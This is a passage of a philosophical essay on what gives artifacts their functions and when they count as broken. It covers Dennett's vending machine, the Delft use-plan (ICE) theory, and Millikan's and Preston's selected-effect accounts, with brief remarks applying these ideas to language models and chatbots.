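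An intentionalist might reply that all this is only evidence of what the maker had in mind, and that the maker's mind settles the question. Dennett denies that the maker's mind can always settle it. He once umpired a baseball game, and on a close play he jerked his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he couldn't say. He argues that even if we could read a person's intentions in the brain as sentences, we might find both intentions written there, and would then have to interpret those sentences too.

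By the end of the same paper, however, Dennett says that users' intentions don't settle what a thing is really for any more than its maker's or anyone else's do. He thinks we should give up the idea that there must be one right answer. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the users decide. The two fit together best if he means that current use is usually a better guide to what the thing will go on being good for. On this reading, nobody needs to find the exact moment when the vending machine began to be for balboas, since there may be no such moment.

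If users can change what an artifact is for, there may sometimes be no right answer about whether it is broken. Lynne Rudder Baker raised a version of this problem in 1987, against Dennett's view that we can predict what a radio will do by taking the "design stance", which means assuming that it is designed and that its parts are working properly. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, report her objection that malfunction in an artifact depends on what its designers or users intend. If she is right, we can't say whether the parts are working properly without referring to somebody's intentions, so we can't use the design stance on its own.

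Vermaas and colleagues add that Dennett himself keeps referring to designers. He discusses predicting a chess computer's moves from knowledge of how it was designed, and he describes reverse engineering as recovering the original engineers' reasons. They conclude that there are two design stances. In the first, we assume only that the thing has parts with functions, while in the second we also assume that a rational designer gave them those functions. They argue from work in engineering, psychology and archaeology that people use both. The owner in Panama needs only the first to work out which coins to stock for change, but an engineer who wants to know why the slot has a certain width may need the second.

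### What designers can still claim

The best argument for giving designers some priority is that an artifact can be defective before anyone has used it. A vending machine that rejects every coin is already defective in the warehouse, where it has no users, plays no part in anyone's practice and contributes to nothing. Eaton makes the same observation about artifacts that break in the factory. Defenders of a practice-based theory can reply that people use other machines of the same kind, but not if the one in the warehouse is the first. So the designer's purpose seems to supply a standard at the start, even if users can later replace it.

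Designers can also limit what they are responsible for. Dennett's stepladder has a folding shelf for a paint bucket, with a label warning that it is not a step. If he stands on the shelf and it gives way, the ladder is not defective. The label works by informing users, so it does not prove the designer's authority. She would have a weaker case if she had intended the same limit but told no one. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas accordingly make the plan of use that designers pass on to users central to their theory of function. Even with the label, we would begin to blame the designer for making the shelf so weak if nearly everyone who owned the ladder stood on it.

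This suggests that much of the designer's authority comes from the buyers. The American engineer built the slot for quarters because the machine's buyers wanted their customers to pay in quarters. Once the buyers want something else, it is hard to see why the engineer's purpose should still set the standard, except as a record of what the manufacturer promised. A defender of designers can reply that this record matters. The Panamanian owner may fairly call her worn machine broken, but it would be unfair of her to expect the American manufacturer to pay for it.

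Dennett extends his argument to robots. When a robot does something ambiguous, its users can ask what it ought to have been doing, and if they can't tell, they can ask the designers. But the designers may have lost the blueprints, and the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they did not foresee and can't decipher. Dennett wrote this in 1990, and much of it fits today's language models, whose mechanisms no engineer wrote. His point is mainly about evidence, though. OpenAI's engineers might be unable to explain how GPT-3 arrives at its answer about arthritis and still know what they wanted the model for.

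### How people classify made things

Psychologists have tested whether people classify artifacts by their makers' purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1992 study in which Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson varied the appearance and intended function of objects. They found that the intended function was neither necessary nor sufficient for people to call something a chair. People didn't use the name for an object made for sitting on if it looked strange enough, but they did use it for an object that looked like a chair, even when its maker had meant it as a plant stand.

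The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that we call something a chair if we can infer that someone successfully made it with the intention that it be a chair. Looks and use are clues to that intention. This explains why beanbag chairs count, although they look little like other chairs, and why we would not reclassify flatirons as doorstops even if people used every flatiron in the world to hold a door open. Malt and Johnson replied that Bloom had not shown why we need the maker's intention at all, or how we find out what it was. In later experiments, Malt and Steven Sloman found that people's choice of name depended on what they were trying to communicate, and that the maker's intention mattered for some purposes but not others.

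The encyclopedia cites evidence that young children sort objects more by shape and by how they move, and that ideas about intention and function emerge only quite late. Deborah Kelemen and Susan Carey hold that people eventually come to think of artifacts as things someone designed for a specific function. If children have to learn to consider the designer's purpose, then its importance to adults isn't evident from the objects' appearance alone, though it may still be the right thing to consider.

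These findings bear only indirectly on the dispute between designers and users, because asking what an artifact is differs from asking what it is for. An artifact can keep its name after losing its original function. People may still call the socket in a car a cigarette lighter when nobody uses it to light cigarettes, and this tells us little about what they would complain of if it stopped working. An experiment closer to the philosophers' question would describe the vending machine after ten years in Panama, say that it now takes only quarters, and ask people whether it is broken.

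Even then, a theorist could reject the answers. Artiga says he is trying to describe the property that artifacts have, not how engineers or ordinary people think of it. Most people could be wrong about functions, as they once were in thinking that whales were fish. Taking a vending machine apart, though, wouldn't settle what it is for in the way that anatomy settled what whales are. Artiga also defends his tests partly by saying that they are intuitively compelling. If most people didn't share those intuitions, he would need another reason to rely on them. The experiments can therefore weaken a theory that rests on what "we" would say, but they can't establish by themselves whose purposes ought to count.

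## How do physical structure and human purpose combine in one object?

The American engineer and the Panamanian owner can disagree about what a vending machine is for, but whatever they intend, it can sell drinks only if its parts can take a coin and release a can. Theories that start from the maker's or user's purposes tend to neglect this physical requirement. Cummins's theory covers what the parts contribute but leaves out what anyone wants from them. Around 2000, Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers began a research program at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands to account for both physical structure and human purpose.

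In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) start with two ways of describing the world, either as physical objects that causally affect one another or as agents who form ideas about the world and act in it. They argue that technical artifacts, meaning things that engineers design, have a "dual nature". A screwdriver is a physical structure, and it also has a function that depends on what people intend. They aimed for a single, coherent account of both.

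### Why one description is not enough

A purely physical description of an artifact leaves out its function. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, retells Kroes's example of a pencil. Someone who had never seen a pencil could measure a six-inch hexagonal stick of wood with lead inside. She might discover that it can write, but she could not deduce that it is for writing. Nor could she deduce an artifact's structure from its function. A clock is any device for keeping time, so knowing that something is a clock doesn't tell you whether it has a pendulum or a quartz crystal.

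Kroes's longer example is the Newcomen steam engine, which drove water pumps. Steam fills a cylinder, and cold water condenses it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushes on a piston, which moves a great beam connected to the pump. We can explain every step from the laws of physics and the engine's layout, and conclude that the engine can drive a pump, but not that it is supposed to.

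Kroes suggested closing this gap with rules of action, such as "If you want to drive a pump, and this engine will drive one, use the engine." De Ridder objected that such rules are too easy to find. An electric guitar can smash loudspeakers, so a rock star who wants to smash some has a good rule for using the guitar, even though guitars are not for smashing loudspeakers.

Describing only people's purposes doesn't work either. De Ridder's mad designer, who intends to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks, fails, as does Evnine's eccentric with his butter airplane. *Reply to Critics* (Kroes and Meijers, 2002) contrasts television sets with money, because you can't understand a television set while ignoring its physical properties.

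The program then had to explain how the two descriptions fit together. If a function is something added to a physical object, we need an account of how it relates to what people have in mind, but if it exists only in people's heads, its relation to the steel and plastic is hard to explain. Yet engineers move between the two descriptions all the time, starting with what a customer wants and ending with a drawing of a physical object.

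### A plan for drying your hair

The program's most detailed answer came from Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who start from actions and introduce functions later. They define a use plan as a series of considered actions with an object by which someone can reach a goal. *Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes 2003) gives the example of a blow-dryer. The plan is to get the dryer, plug it in, switch it on, move it so that warm air flows over your hair while you rub it, switch it off, unplug it and put it back. The order is partly flexible, since you can also unplug the dryer before switching it off.

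In Vermaas and Houkes's example, John wants dry hair. He believes that his plan to use a hair dryer will work, that there is electricity and that he has the necessary skill. He carries out the plan and checks the result. If his hair is still wet, he can continue, give up or fetch a towel. They offer this as a reconstruction of what a rational user would believe and do, and accept that the real John just grabs the dryer and rushes off. Even in the reconstruction, he never has to think about the dryer's function.

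The designer has more to do. She starts with the users' goal and adjusts it to something achievable. She then works out a plan for users to reach it with an object that has a certain physical capacity, here blowing warm air. If no such object exists, she describes one, says how to make it, and checks that the description fits the plan. Finally, she tells users about the plan and sees how well it works for some of them. If their hair stays wet, she can change the plan, redesign the dryer or explain it better.

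On this account, the plan is the main product of designing, and a new object is optional. Anyone who works out a new plan for an existing object and passes it on is also a designer. Advertisements and manuals help communicate plans, and so do features of the object itself, such as a button that people recognise as something to push. Users of more complicated artifacts need training. For example, telling a crew that a nuclear power station is for producing electricity would not be enough to prepare them to run it.

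### When people may ascribe a function

Houkes and Vermaas use plans to say when a person may ascribe a function to an object, that is, say that the object has it. They call their account the ICE theory because it takes elements from intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function, as Houkes and Vermaas (2010) explain in *The ICE-function theory*. In the version that Houkes and Vermaas (2009) give in *Produced to Use*, a person justifiably ascribes the capacity to do F to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if:

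- she believes that the object can do F, and that the plan leads to its goals partly because the object can do F (the I condition);
- she can justify these beliefs from the evidence (the C condition);
- she has communicated the plan to other people and testified to these beliefs, or she has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them (the E condition).

The dryer's designer meets all three conditions. She believes that the dryer can blow warm air and that this is partly why the plan leads to dry hair. She can support both beliefs with physics and tests, and she has passed the plan on through the manual. John also meets the conditions, although his evidence may be only what is printed on the box. De Ridder notes that practical experience can also count as evidence. So a person can ascribe a function to something without knowing how it works inside. This matters for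 trained models because engineers can test a model's answers without knowing how the model produces them.

Each condition excludes some cases. A doctor who prescribes a sugar pill as a placebo does not believe that it has the chemical capacity to relieve pain. Someone who hangs up an old horseshoe for luck believes that it can bring luck, but usually has no good grounds for believing this. A light switch can ignite leaking gas, and a physicist could justify believing this, but nobody has passed on a plan for using switches that way.

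The theory also does not count a designer's every hope, or an artifact's every effect, as a function. The designer of a laser-guided saw may hope that it will prove her skill and win her company a larger share of the market. Vermaas and Houkes exclude these hopes because they are neither physical capacities of the saw nor goals of the plan it comes with. They exclude spreading sawdust, which is an effect of the saw, because the plan does not rely on it.

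Amulets are a harder case. Houkes and Vermaas test theories of function much as Artiga does, but they leave out phantom functions and require a theory to make clear how functions relate to physical structure. They argue that existing theories based on a history of copying fail at least one of their tests, though Beth Preston replies that one of the tests could be dropped. A nazar has no structure that could keep away evil, so under the ICE theory it belongs with the horseshoe. An observer can report that its wearers believe it protects them without ascribing that function to it herself. But a wearer whose whole village vouches for the nazar has testimony that it works, and John may have nothing more than that for his dryer. To exclude the wearer, Houkes and Vermaas would have to add that testimony counts only if someone earlier in the chain had better evidence.

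### Proper use and rational use

Vermaas and Houkes judge a use plan in two ways. Use is rational if the plan is a sensible means to the user's goal, and proper if it follows the designers' plan for the artifact. One of them used a blow-dryer's monotonous noise to soothe a baby. This was rational because it worked, but it was improper, and the designer had given no assurance that it would work. Drying your hair with the dryer while standing in the shower is both improper and irrational, and warranty clauses about improper use apply mainly to cases like this. Use can be proper but irrational if the designers' own plan is unsafe or does not work.

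In their later paper, Houkes and Vermaas describe proper use as following a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because recognised designers made it and passed it on. This account gives users more influence, since a practice they start can become standard. It also allows an artifact to have more than one proper use. For example, some people follow a plan of taking an occasional large dose of aspirin for pain, while others follow a plan of taking a small daily dose to prevent blood clots. If a woman on the small dose gets a headache, that doesn't mean her tablets have failed, because she takes them to prevent clots.

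The view fits the vending machine in Panama well. Selling drinks for balboas may have been rational from the first day, but it became proper only once people recognised it as the machine's normal use.

### Breakdowns and empty tanks

Designers make mistakes, so users who follow the designer's plan (proper use) do not always get what they want (effective use). Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction, roughly, by this gap.

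De Ridder illustrates the original conditions for ascribing a function with a broken phone. A practical joker has secretly removed the microphone. The owner still has good reason to believe that the phone can carry his voice, so he may ascribe that function to it, and the phone malfunctions when he calls his mother. Once he discovers the joke, he no longer believes this. Under the original conditions, he may no longer ascribe the function, even though he now wants to complain that the phone is broken.

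De Ridder solves this by letting the owner believe that the phone has *or should have* the capacity. The owner may think the phone would have carried his voice if nobody had interfered with it, or that it ought to carry his voice, given what its designers told people. If the phone is old, it would be enough for him to know that it used to work and has worn out. De Ridder says these changes are in the spirit of the theory, although Houkes and Vermaas did not make them explicitly.

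De Ridder traces the standard behind the word "should" to designers, in answer to the worry that the theory assumes the standard it needs to explain. We have reason to think that designers are generally competent, and social and legal arrangements entitle us to rely on what they say about their products. If a car won't start, its owner can therefore say that it ought to, even on the day he buys it. If the sound of driving fails one night to put his child to sleep, his only ground for saying that it ought to have worked is that it always had before.

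So most of the explanation of malfunction now lies in what designers communicate and what users may expect. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) themselves say in *Malfunctioning* that much of this explanation comes from their theory of using and designing rather than their theory of functions.

A car with an empty tank is not broken, as Baker also held. It still has the capacity to drive, although turning the key gets the driver nowhere. One of the circumstances that the plan depends on has failed. Similarly, John's dryer does not malfunction during a power cut; he was wrong to believe that there was electricity.

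Careless designers are more of a problem. Suppose a company has seen its chatbot repeat many health myths but sells it for health advice anyway. The company can't justify believing that the chatbot gives accurate advice, so by the ICE conditions it may not ascribe that function to the chatbot. A customer with good reason to trust the advertising may ascribe it, and she can then complain of a malfunction. It would be strange if the company could reply that, given what it knew, the chatbot never had that function. Houkes and Vermaas can still criticise the company for recommending a plan without good reason to believe it would work. That criticism seems right, but it concerns the company and leaves open whether anything is wrong with the chatbot.

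### What does the object itself contribute?

The customer and the company can reach different verdicts because the ICE conditions concern a person's beliefs and evidence. They determine when someone is justified in saying that an object has a function, not whether it has one. This may be all that engineers and buyers need, but it is less satisfying if we want to know what functions are.

Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, discusses Vermaas's attempt to go further. For Vermaas, an object has a function relative to a plan if it actually has the relevant capacity, if any success of the plan is due in part to that capacity, and if the designers selected the object for that capacity and told others about the plan. Vermaas concludes that functions are "epistemically objective and ontologically subjective". In other words, claims about a function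 can be true or false regardless of the speaker's opinion, like claims about when Descartes was born, but functions exist only because of minds, as pains do.

This version makes malfunction harder to explain, because an object that lacks the capacity lacks the function. Vermaas therefore distinguishes between having a capacity and being able to exercise it. The distinction works well for the car with no petrol, but it is harder to apply to the phone with no microphone, which seems to have lost the capacity itself.

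Vaccari's main objection is that the Delft program promises to treat artifacts as both material and intentional but studies almost only the intentional side. It treats the material only as a limit on what people may believe. In real design, the material often plays a more active part. Text messaging, for example, began as a side feature of mobile phones, and furniture designers go back and forth between an idea and the wood in front of them. Vaccari also argues that even Vermaas's version treats a capacity only as something people believe in, since designers select an object because they believe it can do the job.

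This last argument seems too strong. Vermaas requires the object to have the capacity, and a designer's belief can't satisfy that requirement if the object can't do the job. Vaccari's charge fits the original ICE conditions better, because they mention only beliefs.

A theory based on plans is also compatible with materials that behave unexpectedly. Vermaas and Houkes themselves give the example, which Vaccari retells, of a gardener who spills coffee grounds and finds that they stop cats from digging holes in her garden. She can form a plan to use the grounds this way after discovering the effect. Vaccari is right that the theory explains little about how such discoveries happen. But we still couldn't say that the coffee grounds had failed without mentioning what the gardener wanted from them.

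### Functions that engineers can find in the structure

Engineers often talk as though an artifact's function came from its physical structure, without mentioning anyone's goals. In *The physical connection*, Vermaas (2006) finds that the ICE theory can accommodate this for components but not for whole artifacts. Engineers can ascribe functions to components from physical and chemical structure alone, but to ascribe a function to the whole artifact, they have to consider what people use it for and what they do with it.

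Suppose an engineer takes a blow-dryer apart. She can work out from its structure that the coil heats the air, the fan moves it, and together they produce a stream of warm air. But she can't tell from the structure whether that air is for drying hair, stripping paint or soothing babies.

Vermaas (2009), in *The Flexible Meaning of Function in Engineering*, gives a reason to think that the coil's function depends on human purpose, even if it may not appear to. He argues that a full description of a device covers its structure, behavior and function as well as people's actions and goals. When engineers leave out the actions and goals, they still refer to them implicitly. The engineer with the blow-dryer assumes that warm air is the desired result. If somebody wanted a machine for making a soothing noise, the coil would contribute little and the fan a great deal.

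Components also come with use plans, but their users are other designers. The maker of a heating coil tells the designer of the dryer how to mount it and how much current it can take. This gives a standard for judging the coil before anyone builds it into a dryer. The parts of a neural network come with no such instructions, so engineers who study them have only the structure and their knowledge of what the whole model is for.

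### Why two natures?

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, welcomed the Delft program but questioned most of the words in its title. He thought "technical artifacts" was redundant, since all artifacts are products of some technique, and suggested "engineered artifacts" instead. Kroes and Meijers did not object. Mitcham also preferred "character" to "nature", because Aristotle had denied that artifacts have natures. Kroes and Meijers disagreed with this change, because Mitcham described a character as something secondary and they were looking for what is fundamental.

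Mitcham also suspected that the program had extended the mind-body problem from people to things. If philosophers can't explain how a mind relates to a brain, it may not help to describe a screwdriver in the same divided way. Kroes and Meijers reply that they are not asking whether functions ultimately reduce to physics. Even if functions do, engineers would still need both physical and functional descriptions and would need to know how the two fit together. This is a good answer if the program is about how people understand artifacts. It is less convincing if the program is about what artifacts fundamentally are, which Kroes and Meijers also say they want to know.

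Finally, Mitcham asked why there should be only two natures. Artifacts have chemical and dynamic properties as well as physical ones, and uses and adaptations as well as functions. Kroes and Meijers answer that all of these are either intentional or non-intentional, so two classes cover everything. That is true of any division between one sort of thing and everything else, and it does not show that everything on the intentional side works in the same way.

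### Can an artifact do its job and still be bad?

In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) accepts that artifacts have a physical side and an intentional side, but he objects that the Delft researchers treat the intentional side as if it consisted only of functions. Microsoft Word and its free competitor OpenOffice Writer both have the function of producing documents, but people choose between them for other reasons, such as price, ease of use or a commitment to open software.

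Designers also have aims that don't concern the user's goals. In the 1980s, the British company W&T Avery redesigned its shop scales to have four main components instead of eight. The new scales did the same job but cost less to assemble. Microsoft released Windows 95 with more than 13,000 known defects, by one estimate, because reaching the market early was profitable. Vaesen concludes that their purpose alone can't explain why these products are the way they are.

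Vaesen's most important example for judging artifacts is the Tricho System, a device from the 1920s for removing unwanted hair. Clients received X-rays to the face for four minutes, often every week for several months. The treatment removed the hair but also caused skin cancer, and US regulators banned the device in the 1940s. It performed its function and was still a terrible product. Vaesen rejects the objection that its real function was *safe* hair removal, at which it failed. A shaver should also not electrocute anyone or be as loud as an aeroplane, he replies, and the list of things it should not do is endless. A description of its function that included them all would be useless.

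In *Dual-nature and collectivist frameworks for technical artefacts*, Houkes, Kroes and colleagues (2011) reply to Vaesen by distinguishing a stronger and a weaker reading of their framework. They defend the weaker one and say Vaesen's points add to it but are not an alternative. Vaesen had described his own argument in much the same way, so the two positions are close.

Use plans also help with the Tricho System. Vermaas and Houkes expect designers to choose plans that meet requirements of safety and durability, and a hair-removal plan that gives people cancer is a bad plan, even if the machine does what the plan requires. The old Avery scales, by contrast, were expensive to assemble, but a grocer whose scales weighed correctly would have had no reason to complain. So some of the properties Vaesen lists can make an artifact defective without any malfunction, while others matter only to the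 manufacturer.

### How much of a corkscrew is social?

Schyfter (2009), in *The bootstrapped artefact*, argues that the Delft account relies on functions to explain too much and fails to explain functions themselves. His own account starts with how groups classify things. A cat has fur and whiskers whatever we call it, but the leader of a group is leader only because the members treat her as one. An artifact such as a waiter's corkscrew is in between, because the piece of metal would exist without us but is a corkscrew only because people call it one and use it as one. In a society without corks or wine bottles, the idea of a corkscrew would make no sense.

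The same practices provide the standards. Waiters learn the right way to open a bottle from other waiters, who correct their mistakes. Schyfter therefore holds that the corkscrew's function comes from how people use it, so the function can't also explain that use. Any single person who called it a handsaw would be mistaken, but the group as a whole could change what it is.

Houkes and colleagues reply that the two approaches largely agree about typical artifacts, though they describe them in different terms. The approaches disagree about less typical ones, including one-of-a-kind artifacts and types of artifact that are defective, and Houkes and colleagues argue that their own approach handles these better. For example, there is no established practice of using a new kind of corkscrew whose spiral is too short to grip any cork, just as there was none for the first vending machine in the warehouse.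 But the corkscrew's designer may have had good reason to believe that it would work, and may have told people how to use it, which gives Houkes and colleagues a reason to say that it fails.

The ICE theory nevertheless has its own social requirement. A hermit who builds an excellent corkscrew but never tells anyone about it may not ascribe a function to it, because she has not communicated a plan. This seems wrong, since she can tell when it breaks. Houkes and Vermaas could drop the requirement for people who design only for themselves. But communication also allowed John to rely on the designer of his blow-dryer, and the hermit can rely only on herself.

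## Can a history of copying give an artifact its function?

The hermit can also tell that her corkscrew is broken because it used to open bottles and no longer does. Selected-effect theories also base their standard on the past, but on the history of earlier items of the same kind. On these theories, an item's function is whatever those earlier items did that explains why more of them came to exist. People kept making corkscrews because they pulled corks, so a new corkscrew is for pulling corks, whatever its maker had in mind.

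Philosophers developed the idea mainly for living things. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped our ancestors survive and have children with similar hearts, while the noise made no difference, so pumping is the heart's function, without anyone having to intend it. If the same reasoning works for artifacts such as corkscrews, whether one is defective doesn't depend on the wishes of any particular maker or user.

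### How the past sets a standard

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a two-part definition of proper function, the first part of which covers copies. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if it copies features that helped earlier items do F, and if it exists because those items did F. Philosophers call this a direct proper function.

Millikan's main argument for looking to the past concerns defective things. A can opener that can't open a can is still a can opener, which she explains by its descent, through copying, from openers that did open cans. Snapping its blade doesn't change that ancestry, so it keeps its function but fails to perform it. Its abilities can't explain why it belongs in the same category as working openers. Nor can the fact that can openers typically work, because some things typically fail. Most mating displays may attract no mate,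 for example, but they are still mating displays. Resemblance can't explain it either, since a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one.

A history of copying can explain malfunction without appeal to a mind. A diseased heart counts as malfunctioning because earlier hearts pumped and this one can't, and neither fact depends on what anyone thinks. People's thoughts usually play some part in the copying of artifacts, but only as one of its causes. A factory worker who makes can openers without knowing what they are for still makes things for opening cans.

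The past also helps settle the conditions in which a thing should work. We don't call a desk lamp defective for giving no light underwater or at a thousand degrees. For living things, Millikan takes normal conditions to be those in which a species' behavior helped its members survive. For lamps, the matching answer would be a dry room with electricity, because lamps were useful in such rooms and so continued to be made. Defining normal conditions as those in which the lamp works properly would be circular, and average conditions are no better, since the average place in the universe is nearly empty and close to absolute zero. With conditions set by history, a selected-effect theorist can agree with Baker that a car with an empty tank is not broken, without appealing to what its designers intended.

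Millikan accepts a strange consequence of her theory. If scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of you, the double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it would have no ancestors. She replies that she is not describing what people have in mind when they say "function", just as chemists were not describing what people had in mind by "water" when they found that it is H₂O. In the actual world, everything so well organised has had the right sort of history. A thing's present structure is therefore good evidence of its function, though it is not what gives the thing that function, just as red litmus paper is good evidence of acid but does not make a liquid acidic.

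Artifacts without ancestors appear whenever someone invents a new kind of thing, so they are harder to set aside than a double that will never exist.

### The chameleon and the new can opener

Living things produce novelties too. A chameleon on an unusual piece of bark may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. The shade wasn't copied from an earlier one, yet it seems to be for hiding the animal. The second part of Millikan's definition explains why. The mechanism that changes the skin's color is a copy of earlier mechanisms that hid chameleons by matching their skin to their surroundings. Its direct proper function is therefore to hide the animal, which it does by producing a suitable color. The new shade has a derived function, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. If the mechanism goes wrong and turns the chameleon bright green on brown bark, the green is still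 supposed to hide the animal, even though it fails to.

Millikan treats human intentions in the same way. She thinks our capacity to form intentions has an evolutionary history, and that the function of an intention is to bring about what is intended. If an inventor intends to make something that opens cans, and carries out her intention, the resulting device has the derived proper function of opening cans. It has this function even if it works on a new principle, and even if it doesn't work at all. Millikan recalls that Christopher Robin, the boy in A. A. Milne's children's books, said of a train brake he had made, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She is amused that he calls it very good, but sees nothing wrong with calling it a brake.

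So Millikan, like Neander, appeals to the inventor's intention to say what the first can opener is for. But Millikan also explains how an intention can set a standard, which Neander does not. Her explanation offers a reply to Eaton's complaint that it would take magic to get a goal into an object, because the chameleon's skin mechanism produces the color through ordinary causes alone, and the color can still be wrong.

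Derived functions are also harder to acquire than the functions intentionalists attribute to artifacts. The second part of the definition applies only to something that the earlier device produced. When a woman hammers with her shoe, her intention produces the hammering but not the shoe, so the shoe gets no new function from her. The matchstick spacecraft does get a function, because its mad designer built it to fly.

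For most artifacts, direct and derived functions coincide. A factory can opener is copied from openers that worked, and its manufacturer also intends it to open cans. Artiga objects to this duplication, as he does to Preston's. But the two functions can differ. The first manufacturer to cast new flatirons for sale as doorstops copies irons that pressed clothes but intends the new ones to hold doors. Millikan's definition gives such an iron both functions, so a buyer who can't press a shirt with it has a complaint based on its direct function but not on its derived one.

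Some critics, including Beth Preston, think the notion of a derived function is confused. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that doubts about whether Millikan's theory can give functions to new traits rest on common misunderstandings, and that every selected-effect theory needs derived functions. The chameleon example makes this plausible. A critic could answer that only the skin mechanism has a function and that the shade is just how it performs that function. That may be enough for a chameleon, whose color stays part of the animal, but a can opener soon passes from its inventor to other people, who need to know whether it is broken.

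### Where intentions come from

Preston keeps direct proper functions but drops derived ones. She accepts that people's intentions help cause artifacts to be copied, but denies that the intentions come first. A child who grows up in a house with plates learns to eat from them and wash them, and if she becomes a potter, she may want to make some. Her wish is as much a product of a culture with plates as the plates are. Likewise, people can intend to put a plate under a flowerpot only where there are both plates and potted plants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her conclusion about purposes and proper functions: "Both are produced and reproduced through the self-same social process."

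Preston is probably right about where most intentions come from, but an intention can have causes and still set a standard. The potter learned from her culture to want a plate that holds food, and if her plate cracks in half, it has still failed to be what she wanted. Preston's observation counts more strongly against the idea that makers are free to decide what their products are for, because someone who makes an ordinary plate adopts a purpose that already existed.

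Crawford Elder draws the bolder conclusion that a history of copying can give an artifact its essential properties. He describes "copied kinds", whose members share a distinctive shape or make-up, a proper function and a usual place among other things. Cats' whiskers, for example, have a typical form, are inherited because they helped earlier cats feel their way in the dark, and grow in a useful position on the face. Floor lamps also have a typical form, are copied from household to household because they light up dark rooms, and stand near chairs and sofas. Elder says of the history behind an artisan's work that "it shapes his shaping", and the lamp's essential properties come from that history, which began long before the artisan picked up his tools.

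Elder wants to show that artifacts are as real as cats. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Creations of the Mind* traces the opposite view to Aristotle, on the grounds that artifacts depend on human purposes, and explains that Elder uses copied kinds to deny this dependence. However, people copy lamps because they want to see at night, so human wants are among the causes in the history he describes. His argument shows only that a lamp's function doesn't depend on its maker's wishes. His theory also leaves out some familiar objects, such as neckties. People have copied neckties for generations, but Elder admits that they don't appear to have a proper function, so they are not a copied kind.

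### From Basset Hounds to forks

If hearts and forks get their functions in the same way, something should connect natural selection with the history of tools. Eaton finds the connection in animals and plants that people have bred. Breeders choose the individuals with the traits they want from a varied population and let only those mate. In nature nobody chooses, and animals with less useful traits leave fewer young. Eaton regards the difference as one of degree, since deliberate breeding mainly makes the process faster and more likely to succeed.

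Her example is the Basset Hound, whose long ears are prone to infection because they let in little air. Breeders developed the dog to track small game, and its ears trap scent near the nose. Few people in the United States now hunt with Bassets, but breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them cute. The ears still look the same, but their function has changed because breeders now select for them for a different reason.

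Eaton then applies this to the fork. It developed out of the knife, perhaps because cooks had trouble holding meat steady while they carved. Early forks had two widely spaced prongs for carving and serving. Later ones had three and then four, which were better for carrying food to the mouth. Once people had forks for spearing food, table knives no longer needed sharp points, and Europeans were glad to be rid of the points because pointed knives looked like weapons. At each step, people chose among variants and copied the ones they preferred. Eaton counts an artifact as successful if some members of society value what it does, even if its maker had other plans. A belt buckle that once stopped a bullet still has the function of fastening a belt, because nobody copied buckles for their ability to stop bullets.

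Manufacturers copied the ancestors of Dennett's vending machine because they sold drinks for quarters. If only copying matters, the machine is still for taking quarters after ten years of taking balboas in Panama, and when it wears down until it takes only quarters, it is working perfectly. A selected-effect theorist could avoid this surprising result by also counting people's reasons for keeping an object in service. The owner kept repairing the machine because it took balboas. But then a single owner's purpose can give a single machine its function, which brings the theory much closer to the user-based theories it was meant to replace.

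Dan Sperber's example of seedless grapes ties human purposes to biological functions even more closely than the Basset does. In *Seedless Grapes*, Sperber (2007) argues that the fruit still has the biological function of attracting animals that eat it and spread the plant, even though without seeds it seems to serve only the people who eat it. Here the animals are people, who spread the vine by growing new plants from pieces of old ones. The grapes serve the grower's purpose by helping the vine reproduce, and vice versa. A vine with fruit that nobody will eat fails the grower and is also unlikely to leave descendants. Sperber concludes that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time.

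The grapes support Eaton's claim that there is no sharp break between nature and breeding. They give less support for extending that claim from breeding to forks, because vines reproduce themselves and forks don't. Eaton acknowledges this difference, and also that artifacts have no genes and do not form species. Preston raises a more basic objection in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, arguing that the concept of selection does not pick out proper functions correctly and that biological fitness has no counterpart in culture. She recommends studying how people reproduce and use things instead.

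Selection might be the wrong concept for artifacts, as Artiga's umbrella example shows. The umbrella would be for keeping off rain even if it were the only model that had ever existed. People would copy it because it kept them dry, without having chosen it over anything. Eaton says that an artifact is fit if it meets human needs and desires well, but this measures how much people value it rather than how many offspring it has. So a selected-effect theory of artifacts need not appeal to the maker's mind, but it still depends on somebody having valued what earlier artifacts did.

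### Prototypes and talismans

The main objection to Preston's version of the theory concerns things with no successful ancestors. In 2003, Vermaas and Houkes proposed four tests for theories of artifact function. The first requires a theory to distinguish an artifact's proper function from its passing uses, and the last requires it to assign functions to new kinds of artifact. They argued that a theory that relies on copying and leaves out intentions fails the last test, and that only a theory based on intentions could pass all four.

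Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replies that theories like theirs fail the first test. If so, neither kind of theory passes every test, and the tests may be inconsistent. She would give up the requirement about new artifacts to preserve the social side of function, which is so noticeable in everyday life.

On her view, the first can opener has no proper function. If it works, it has a system function, because it contributes to preparing dinner. If it doesn't work, it has neither kind of function, and its inventor can say that her plan failed but not that her can opener is defective. This is tolerable for a lone inventor but harder to accept once she starts selling openers. If every opener in her first batch is useless, none has an ancestor that opened a can, so no customer's opener has malfunctioned. If the first opener works and she makes a physically identical copy, the copy has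 the proper function of opening cans but the original does not.

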